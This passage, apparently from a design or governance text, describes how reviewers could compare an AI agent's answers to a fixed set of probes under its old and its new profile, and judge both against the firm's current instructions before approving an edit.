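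Reviewers would also need to know how an edit changes the agent's behaviour, which its wording may not show. Before approving an edit, they could give the agent the same set of probes with the old profile and with the new one, using its current memories both times. They should judge both sets of answers by the firm's current instructions. If they preferred whichever version was closer to the agent's original behaviour, they would reject edits that corrected a flawed starting profile.
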